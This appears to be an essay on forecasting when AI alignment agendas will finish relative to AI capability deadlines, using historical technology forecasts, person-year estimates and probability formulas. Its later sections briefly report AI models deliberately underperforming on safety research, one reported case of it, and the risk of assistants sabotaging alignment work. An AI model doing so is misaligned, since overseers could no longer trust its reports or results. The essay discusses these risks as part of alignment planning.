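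Experts may do better when asked to describe a technology than when asked to predict a cost or a date. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2024), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customising it needed. They then looked at how quickly costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. The cost ranges they built this way for solar cells, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. They tested the method only in hindsight and on three technologies, but a funder could adapt it by asking interpretability researchers which parts of their work they would have to redo for each new model. Researchers can probably answer that more reliably than they can say when they will finish.

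### The Human Genome Project

People who argue that slow early progress can hide exponential growth often cite the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 as a 15-year programme to sequence human DNA. In the version on the personal blog akkartik (2007), researchers had mapped only about 1% of the genome after nine years, which looked like failure to "linear thinkers", but then finished early. People usually tell the story to show that 1% is only seven doublings from 100%.

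The project's output does not match this story. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) reported in *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) that public databases held 180 million bases of human DNA, 6% of the genome's 3 billion. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* gives the 1998 total as a "disappointing 10 percent", presumably because that figure includes unfinished sequence. A year later, nine years after the project began, NHGRI counted 821 million bases, or 27%.

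| Date | Finished sequence | Finished sequence plus rough draft |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | 6% | about 10% |
| September 1999 | 14% | 27% |
| Spring 2000 | — | 73% |
| June 2000 | 24% | 85% |
| April 2003 | 99% | 99% |

(The last row gives the share of the part the project had set out to sequence.)

In 1998, about 6% of the human genome sequence was finished, and laboratories could finish about 90 million bases a year. At that pace the rest would have taken 31 years, but it took four and a half. A forecast that the finished total would double every year would have been quite accurate, predicting about four years, but the growth was not smooth. The total including draft sequence went from one billion bases to 2.18 billion in four months, by NHGRI's count, while finished sequence took almost three years to go from 24% to 99%.

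The sudden rise came from a decision to scale up. The project's early goals mostly concerned genome maps and better technology, and NHGRI wrote in 1998 that its researchers had met or exceeded all of them. They had only recently begun sequencing human DNA on a large scale. According to MIT News, the full-scale draft phase began in March 1999 and cost about $300 million over 14 months. Completing 1% of the map therefore did not mean that 1% of the task was done, according to the blog.

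The people running the Human Genome Project moderately overestimated how long it would take and what it would cost. In 1998 they planned to finish a draft by the end of 2001. After a successful pilot phase, and with private competitors close behind, they moved the date to spring 2000, according to The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*. They announced the draft in June 2000. The project ended in 2003 instead of 2005 and cost the United States $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion, according to Powledge's *Whither NHGRI?*.

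The Human Genome Project's goal also left out some of the hardest work. NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) explains that the project excluded the highly repetitive 10% or so of the genome that its methods could not recover. Another group published the first complete human genome in 2022. Biologists could do a great deal without the missing tenth, but it is less clear that an interpretability tool would be useful if it left out the tenth of a model that was hardest to read.

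### AI benchmarks and mathematics

AI forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious.

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model then scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge and, slightly, on video recognition. They overestimated progress only on a test of whether an image classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters the image, where they expected about 70% and the best result was about 67%. This was the only one of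 the four benchmarks that measured something close to safety. One benchmark in one year is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasters will underestimate progress in safety research as they did in capabilities research.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and scored some of its questions in 2025. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, but an AI reached that standard in July 2025.

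Longer-range forecasts are harder to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by more than six years, but nobody knows yet which, or in which direction. Framing the question differently could also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The paper concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration. Benchmarks offer quicker feedback, but scores on the leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

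### Nuclear power, fusion and driverless cars

Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the 1950s. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 solar modules cost about 2,300 times less per watt than in 1956, after inflation, while American nuclear electricity had become more expensive. Farmer and Lafond, drawing on a 2009 study by Mark Cooper, write that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They name herding, shared information and vested interests as possible biases in expert forecasts. In the nuclear case, utilities also ordered many different designs, and regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction. Extending the record of rising costs would have produced a more accurate forecast than the experts made.

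Fusion is the case most like an alignment agenda with a promising measure of progress. To get useful energy from fusion, physicists have to keep a gas dense and hot enough for long enough. They measure this with the triple product, which is the gas's density times its temperature times how long it holds its energy. From about 1970 to the mid-1990s, the record triple product roughly doubled every two years, until it was within a factor of ten of what a power plant needs. The record for machines that confine the gas with magnets then hardly rose for more than two decades.

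The next large step needed a much bigger machine, ITER, which seven partners, including the European Union, agreed in 2006 to build in France. They planned to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule ITER published in 2024, research will start in 2034 and operation with the full fusion fuel in 2039. Money mattered as well. In 1976 the US government drew up a plan that tied the date of a demonstration plant to the yearly budget. Under the plan, the lowest budget would never produce one, and spending later fell below even that level. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, but it used a different method from ITER's, and the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

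A forecaster in 1995 could have extrapolated from 25 years of steady doubling. The trend had lasted because each new machine was affordable enough to build within a few years. An alignment team could face a similar problem when its method works on small models and the next test needs a frontier-scale training run.

How far forecasts about driverless cars missed depends on what counts as success. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so his forecast was off by about three years if a service in one small area counts. Other predictions were much further off. In 2016 Lyft co-founder John Zimmer expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than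 a million robotaxis the following year.

By late 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week on city streets. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has also had to issue software recalls, including one in December 2025 over how its cars behaved around school buses. The technology is spreading, but unusual situations still cause trouble 14 years after Brin's forecast. Early demonstrations were poor evidence of how long it would take to handle those situations.

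### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take even when they know similar ones ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. Even when asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they estimated 49 days on average.

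Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. The average cost overrun varied enormously by type:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar farms | 1% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Nuclear power plants | 120% |
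| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Storage of nuclear waste | 238% |

Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to modularity, the extent to which builders can repeat the same small unit. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders have had plenty of practice by the halfway point. A nuclear plant is useless until nearly all of it is complete.

His remedy is to base the forecast on how a reference class of similar projects turned out, not on the plan. If a research team estimates five years and is as optimistic as the students, the work will take about eight years. This is only a rough guide, because writing a thesis is a familiar task and cost overruns are not the same as delays. Builders also know that a dam can be built, while alignment researchers usually don't know whether their method can work at all. These records are therefore more likely to understate the delay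 than overstate it.

### Studies that scored many forecasts

Famous mistakes are a biased sample because people remember them for being so wrong. A few researchers have instead scored whole sets of forecasts.

Richard Albright (2002) revisited a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate in those fields to their long, steady trends in cost and performance.

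Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) compared the dates in a large collection of technology forecasts with the dates on which the events happened. Of the nine characteristics they tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. But more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

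Forecast events were as likely to arrive early as late, so a funder can't correct every forecast with one rule, such as adding 50% to the time. The planning fallacy describes people's estimates for their own projects, but many technology forecasts come from outsiders.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They asked experts to rate each forecast and found accuracy "quite high" overall, with forecasts about information technology much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons. This seems to contradict the finding that accuracy falls with time because the studies used different standards. A forecast that some kind of sensor will exist by 2020 can be right without specifying the year it will appear, but an alignment funder needs to know the year.

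### How often slow trends jump

Some supporters of a slow agenda hope for a breakthrough that will make its past pace irrelevant. AI Impacts searched the history of about 38 technological measures for such jumps. It found ten that were clearly worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

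In the trends AI Impacts studied, the average chance per year of a jump worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate was about 2%, and the chance of one worth more than a century was about 0.1%. Over five years, those chances come to about 10% and 0.5%. They are probably too high for an ordinary measure, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people thought had jumped.

Even a jump may not be enough. If an index stands at 4 and gains one point a year, ten years' progress at once takes it only to 14. Reaching 100 would take 96 years' progress at once, which is close to the size of jump that AI Impacts rarely found. A slow agenda can still have a breakthrough, but supporters who expect one within a few years need a reason specific to that agenda.

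### What separates the two kinds of error

The table sets out four possible explanations for why some forecasts were too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

| Case | Error | Repeatable units? | Measurable output? | Funding | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Too pessimistic | Yes | Yes | Grew | Fixed |
| Human genome | Too pessimistic | Yes | Yes | Grew | Fixed, without the hardest part |
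| AI benchmarks since 2021 | Too pessimistic | Partly | Yes | Grew | Fixed |
| Nuclear power | Too optimistic | Rarely | Yes | Grew, then fell | Became stricter |
| Fusion | Too optimistic | No | Yes | Fell in the US | Widened from physics to a working plant |
| Driverless cars | Too optimistic | Cars yes, road situations no | Partly | Grew | Open-ended |

How easily progress can be measured does not explain whether forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Nuclear costs and fusion's triple product were both easy to measure, yet forecasters were too optimistic about the finished technology. However, Albright's results suggest that a steady, measurable trend makes forecasts more accurate.

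Funding grew in all three cases where forecasts were too pessimistic, and it shrank for fusion. Driverless cars are a clear counterexample, since companies spent tens of billions of dollars on them and still finished late. Even where funding and progress grew together, the funding may not have caused the progress, because investors put more money into work that is already going well.

The explanation based on repeatable units has better support. It fits two cases where forecasts were too pessimistic and two where they were too optimistic, and the overruns in Flyvbjerg's much larger collection also support it. Meng and colleagues found that their models forecast lower costs in 2030 for the more modular technologies. There is some evidence within nuclear power too, since costs appear to have fallen in South Korea, where builders repeated a few standard designs. But *Probabilities of reaching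 required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that small modular technologies, though they can spread faster than centralised ones, are particularly hard to project, especially at an early stage.

Forecasters were too pessimistic in the three cases where the goal was a number on a fixed scale, and too optimistic in the three where it was a system that had to work under conditions nobody had fully listed. But six cases is a small sample, and it is easier to see that a requirement was open-ended once the project is late. One could argue, for example, that fusion's requirements were never open-ended because physics has fixed them all along.

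Who made the forecast also matters. Many of the over-optimistic forecasts came from people building or selling the technology, while the solar projections came from outside modellers. The genome project's leaders were an exception, since they were somewhat too cautious about their own work. In alignment, nearly all forecasts come from insiders.

### Where interpretability, oversight and verification fit

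Interpretability researchers often work on problems with fixed requirements, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given task or scoring higher on a given set of planted faults. Results on these may well arrive sooner than people expect, especially now that AI agents can run many of the experiments. Building a reliable check for dangerous faults in any new model is more like building driverless cars. The tool must handle rare faults that nobody has listed, and researchers may have to redo part of the work whenever developers change how they build models. Progress so far towards Amodei's 2027 target fits the pattern of overly optimistic forecasts. A funder should therefore be slow to accept an early date for the full check, even from a team that has beaten its forecasts on the narrower tasks.

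Progress on scalable oversight has been similarly uneven. On one task with known answers, AI agents nearly closed the weak-to-strong performance gap in five days. A forecast extrapolated from the human researchers' record would have been far too pessimistic. Anthropic's lack of progress on fuzzy tasks in 2025 looks more like the delays that unusual road situations caused for driverless cars. Because the systems they have to judge keep improving, overseers also have to meet stricter requirements over time, as nuclear power did.

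In verification, writing proofs for a fixed statement resembles sequencing a genome. The work divides into many small steps that a computer can check, and more spending on computing gets more of them done. In mathematics, forecasts based on how long people used to take have already turned out far too pessimistic, and the same could happen for ordinary software. Specifying safe behaviour has none of these advantages, and developers may add to the specification each time a system causes unforeseen harm. Someone forecasting a verified AI system should estimate the two parts separately, leaning towards an earlier date for the proof and a later one for the specification.

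## Comparing the finishing date with the deadline when AI speeds up both

A forecast of an agenda's finishing date means little until someone compares it with the deadline. Both dates are uncertain, and the AI systems that bring the deadline closer can also do some of the research. The simplest approach is to estimate how much work remains for people, leaving out AI's help.

### Counting person-years

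Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge, made such an estimate in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). He asked several AI models how many person-years researchers had spent on AI safety since 2001. Some of their ranges did not overlap, so he kept the lowest and highest figures, 3,600 and 27,000, with about 10,000 in the middle. He also got estimates for three older problems.

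| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, to the end of the Apollo programme | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, a famous question in computer science | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 (unsolved when he wrote) |
| AI safety | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 (unfinished) |

Dearnaley then looked at what the older fields had achieved after a similar amount of work. By about 1870, steam engineers had put in 3,600 person-years and had the safety valve and much of thermodynamics. By 10,000 person-years, they were close to done. Rocket engineers had put in 27,000 by 1954, when most informed people thought a Moon landing was at least decades away. He thinks alignment is less finished than steam safety was at the same point, but further along than rocketry. He guesses that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine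 checking that supervised AI could take over. He calls this a gut feeling but is "rather certain" that the figure is below 40%.

If 10,000 person-years are 10% to 20% of the work, the whole job will take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. With the full range of 3,600 to 27,000, it could take from 18,000 to 270,000. Alignment could therefore take about as much work as steam safety, or roughly ten times as much.

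Person-years are also a poor guide to when a missing idea will turn up. Boiler inspection took about two-thirds of the effort on steam safety, while thermodynamics took only 500 to 1,200 person-years. If alignment depends on an idea that few people are equipped to look for, as P versus NP seemed to, a bigger workforce may not help much. Dearnaley doubts that alignment depends on such an idea, because safety engineers in most fields succeed by adding one precaution after another. That comparison is weaker for AI systems that might look for ways around the precautions, since boilers don't do that.

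His projection for the next five years depends only on the share of the work already done and the field's growth rate. Using figures from Stephen McAleese, he estimates growth at about 20% a year. At that rate, both the number of researchers and the total work done will be 2.5 times as large in five years, so 10% done becomes 25% and 20% becomes 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year immediately, there would be 7.6 times as many researchers after five years but only four times as much accumulated work, because most of them would have arrived recently. That would bring the share done to between 40% and 80%.

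Growth of 50% may be possible. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and Dearnaley thinks the field lacks money more than it lacks candidates or mentors. He accepts that expanding faster might mean doing less research at first, to free money for training, but the projection doesn't include this reduction.

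### Whether more effort brings proportional progress

The projection also assumes that progress is proportional to accumulated effort, which hasn't been true in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

How steeply returns fall depends on the unit. Each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had, so a researcher's contribution rose when measured in transistors even as it fell when measured in doublings. Alignment has no agreed unit, so nobody can work out a comparable figure. Two common causes of diminishing returns probably still apply: researchers tend to try the easier ideas first, and a larger field duplicates more work.

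Suppose that progress grows with the square root of accumulated effort, so that four times the work brings twice the progress. Starting from 10% to 20% done, the projection changes like this:

| Growth of the field | Total effort after five years | Done, if progress is proportional to effort | Done, if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 2.5 times | 25–50% | 16–32% |
| 50% a year | 4 times | 40–80% | 20–40% |

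The effect on the finishing date is even larger. At 20% annual growth, a field that is 10% to 20% done finishes in 9 to 13 years if progress is proportional to effort, and in 18 to 25 years if progress is proportional to the square root of effort. The log-uniform model described earlier is also discouraging for all-or-nothing problems, because each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success.

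Dearnaley warns that the last 20% of a job usually takes as long as the first 80%. In his best case, the field would be 80% done after five years. If the remaining 20% needs as much work as everything before it, finishing would take about two more years, even with the field still growing by 50% a year.

The latest evidence about returns to research comes from AI capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, thinks part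 of the gain came from progress getting easier. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he gives reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as an example.

None of this shows that alignment research also has good returns. If returns are steady in capabilities research but falling in alignment research, the alignment field will have to grow faster than the capabilities field to keep pace with it.

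### The chance that the solution comes first

In 2022 the research group Apart Research compared when alignment might be solved with when AGI might arrive. At a meeting in London, 14 people wrote down when they expected AGI, but very few of them had ever estimated when researchers would solve alignment. The latest estimate from those who had was 2037. Apart Research treated the solution date as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047. It compared this with AGI forecasts from the website Metaculus and calculated a 59% chance that alignment would be solved first.

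A result above 50% roughly means that the AGI forecasts were mostly later than 2037. If the deadline were 2029, give or take two years, the same solution date would have only a 22% chance of coming before it.

One reader objected that Apart Research had treated the two dates as independent, which the reader thought very unlikely. Apart Research agreed that the dates might affect each other and said the calculation was only an illustration.

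It is easy to allow for this if both dates are normally distributed. Let *S* be the expected solution date and *D* the expected deadline, with standard deviations *s* and *d*. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if an early deadline tends to go with an early solution, and negative if it tends to go with a late one. The chance that the solution comes first is

Φ((*D* − *S*) ÷ √(*s*² + *d*² − 2*rsd*))

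Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The square root is the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates.

Suppose the solution is expected in 2032, with a standard deviation of four years, and the deadline in 2029, with a standard deviation of two. The expected gap, *D* − *S*, is −3 years. If the two dates are uncorrelated, the gap's standard deviation is √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 years, so the chance of finishing in time is Φ(−0.67), or about 25%.

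| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 years | 29% |
| 0 | 4.5 years | 25% |
| +0.5 | 3.5 years | 19% |

A positive correlation between the two dates lowers this agenda's chance of finishing in time, because the agenda is expected to finish three years late. It can finish in time only if the gap turns out very different from that, for example if a solution comes quickly while the deadline stays where it was. If the dates tend to move together, a quick solution usually comes with an early deadline, and the agenda is still late. For an agenda expected to finish three years early, with the same standard deviations, a correlation of +0.5 instead raises the chance from 75% to 81%.

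AI labour is the most obvious reason to expect a positive correlation between the finishing date and the deadline. If models turn out better at research than people expect, they will probably bring both dates forward. A frightening accident could make the correlation negative, since governments might respond by slowing AI development and paying for more safety research, which would make the deadline later and the solution earlier. A commercial race could do the same if companies brought the deadline forward by moving staff and computing power out of safety work. I think a positive correlation is more likely overall, but nobody has enough data to estimate it.

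The normal distribution is only an approximation, partly because it gives some probability to dates that have already passed. Excluding those dates lowers the 25% to about 20%. The formula also treats the solution as a single event, so it suits a proof better than a detector that is useful even when half finished.

### Deadline forecasts in late 2026

The deadline in the example was invented, and forecasters disagree about the real one by decades.

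Many short forecasts start from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours. If that pace continues, by autumn 2028 models will be able to complete a task that takes a working year (about 2,000 hours) half the time. At the January pace, they would reach that point in early 2029.

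The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons were less reliable, since a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move the forecast by only a little over four months.

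Whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real research matters more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the sceptic Ramez Naam, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times what Google measured. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam found that the difference was growing, so the real delay could be longer.

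Naam's data come from messier work than METR's tasks, so they are probably a better guide to when AI could run a whole research project alone. But AI can speed up research well before that. METR thinks AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

That finding is the main reason the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI.

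METR's evidence is hard to check, however, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of these rely on Anthropic's data too, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

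The project's forecasts have moved in both directions:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
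- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model gave a chance of less than 4% to the AI-driven acceleration that they inferred from METR's report less than three months later.

A deadline forecast that can move by a year or more within a few months needs a wide margin, even when the forecasters follow the evidence closely.

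Other groups give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The 2023 survey that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task also gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to Sarma and colleagues.

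| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dearnaley, March 2026 | Date by which alignment must work | 5–20 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms very strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
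| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

These are different milestones. A system could be dangerous long before it outperforms strong professionals in every occupation, so the later dates don't show that alignment researchers have 20 years. The deadline could also come later than the first superhuman AI researcher. Davidson separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings moved him strongly towards an earlier date for automation, but only moderately towards runaway acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. If progress does slow, alignment researchers might have years to work with very capable AI assistants before the most dangerous systems arrive.

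The chance that the agenda due in 2032 finishes before the deadline depends heavily on which deadline is used. With a deadline of 2027 and a standard deviation of one year, the chance is 11%. With a deadline of 2047 and a standard deviation of ten years, it is 92%. A funder who finds both equally plausible should average the two chances, which gives about 50%. This average assumes that the solution date is the same in both cases. If the 2032 date depends on help from highly capable AI, and such AI doesn't arrive until the 2040s, the solution will also be delayed.

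### Which alignment research AI can speed up

The forecasts of a short deadline already factor in AI speeding up AI research. A finishing date extrapolated from the work of human researchers alone can't be compared with those forecasts, so the forecaster also has to estimate how much AI will help the agenda.

In March 2026, Africa divided alignment work into four kinds by how soon AI could take them over. He thinks the most important factor is whether someone can specify the task clearly and check the result with little effort.

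| Kind of work | Example | Africa's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Training a sparse autoencoder with given settings | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Working out what a circuit represents | Faster, but with unexpected obstacles |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as fast, with no leap within 18 months |
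| Strategic judgement | Choosing which agenda to pursue | Probably the last to be automated |

In three of the five agendas he considered, researchers had not yet found the right precise questions, so he advised funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out specified tasks. More such researchers would add to Dearnaley's person-years but do little to bring the finishing date forward.

The experiments in which AI agents nearly closed the weak-to-strong performance gap fit the first row. Africa seems to have been too cautious about mathematics, which he expected to lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months. Eight months after he wrote, the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. His caution about judgement has held up better so far. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful,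 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, also cautions that the recent acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

The work that AI can't speed up limits the total gain. Suppose an agenda would take people ten years, six of them on tasks that AI can do ten times faster and four on judgement that it can't speed up. With AI, the agenda takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the agenda would still take four years. If AI did the first part ten times faster and also doubled the speed of the judgement, the total would be 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 years, so even modest help with judgement would save more time than any further speed-up of the rest.

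When AI takes over the specified tasks, results that used to take years can arrive within months, and for a while the agenda's progress curve may look exponential. Once those tasks are done, progress slows to the pace of the work that needs judgement. In the example, a forecaster who extrapolated from the steep part of the curve would expect the whole agenda to finish in one year instead of 4.6.

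Carlsmith is more hopeful about the remaining work. He distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate other experimental science, from conceptual research, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely. Automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to automate conceptual research safely, for instance by testing how well an oversight method helps people judge conceptual arguments. The first milestone in his plan is the one Leike proposed, a trustworthy AI that matches the best human alignment researchers but could still need human supervision.

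Carlsmith sees several ways to miss that milestone even with capable AI. Alignment is a young field with few worked examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers may not put in the tedious effort needed to automate each job. The AI might also produce work that only looks good, or deliberately underperform. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A forecaster who assumes that AI labour is as useful for alignment as it is for other research may therefore predict too early a finishing date.

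### Why capabilities research may gain more

Gao's model at the beginning assumed that AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, in which case whichever is behind stays behind. On current evidence, AI probably speeds up capabilities research more, at least at first.

Capabilities researchers can often test an idea by checking whether it improves a model's benchmark score. Suppose that a capabilities programme and an alignment agenda would each take ten years without AI, and that AI can speed up eight years of the programme's work tenfold, but only six years of the agenda's. The programme would then take 2.8 years and the agenda 4.6, so alignment would finish almost two years later. The shares are invented, but Africa's and Carlsmith's arguments both suggest that alignment has the larger share of work that is hard to check.

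Carlsmith finds it somewhat comforting that evaluation problems also slow capabilities research and many other kinds of valuable work, which gives companies good reason to solve them. But the solutions could come too late if AI has already automated enough capabilities research to start a rapid acceleration.

Alignment researchers may also have worse access to the best AI than capabilities researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One reason given for expecting internal use was that computing power used to serve customers isn't available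 for the company's own research. If those expecting internal use are right, alignment researchers at universities and non-profits will have weaker assistants than the capabilities teams whose systems they are trying to make safe. Alignment teams inside the companies would have the same models as the capabilities teams but would have to compete with them for computing power.

The interviews took place more than a year ago, and only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part. The interviews still show why an agenda pursued outside a company might need a different finishing date from one pursued inside, even if both use the same methods.

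### How a slowdown would move the deadline

A deliberate slowdown is the most direct way to help an agenda that is behind. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. In the example with a solution due in 2032, a deadline of 2029 and no correlation, a delay would have these effects:

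| Delay to the deadline | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 67% |

The figures in the table are calculated as if alignment research continues at full speed during the slowdown. If the slowdown also stops AI assistants from improving, the agenda may slip too. If a two-year delay pushes the solution back by six months, the chance of finishing in time is 37% instead of 41%. The forecaster also has to consider how likely the slowdown is. With a 20% chance of a two-year delay and an 80% chance of no delay, the agenda's chance of finishing in time is about 28%, only slightly higher than with no prospect of a slowdown.

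A pause of a given length achieves more when AI is already speeding up research. Suppose AI doubles the pace of both fields, which halves the time left until each date and the uncertainty around it. The chance that the solution comes first stays at 25%. But a one-year pause would raise it to 41%, as much as a two-year pause would have at the old pace, because alignment researchers get twice as much done during the year.

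This favours pausing when AI can do a lot of alignment research but is not yet too dangerous to use. Dearnaley also proposes stopping close to AGI, so that people can benefit from such systems while alignment research catches up. But the right moment would be hard to choose, especially if companies keep their best models internal and governments don't know how capable those models are. Waiting longer for better assistants also raises the risk that those assistants will sabotage the work.

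Carlsmith doubts that governments and companies will manage a long global pause. If they manage only a short one, he thinks much depends on whether developers can safely automate alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. According to Transformer, he has written that international coordination and serious investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

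An unfinished agenda might also help bring about a slowdown. Dearnaley suggests that being 40% or 50% done in five years could be enough to convince the world that building superintelligence is still too dangerous. A team that can't yet fix a model's deception might be able to prove it, and governments could respond by postponing the deadline.

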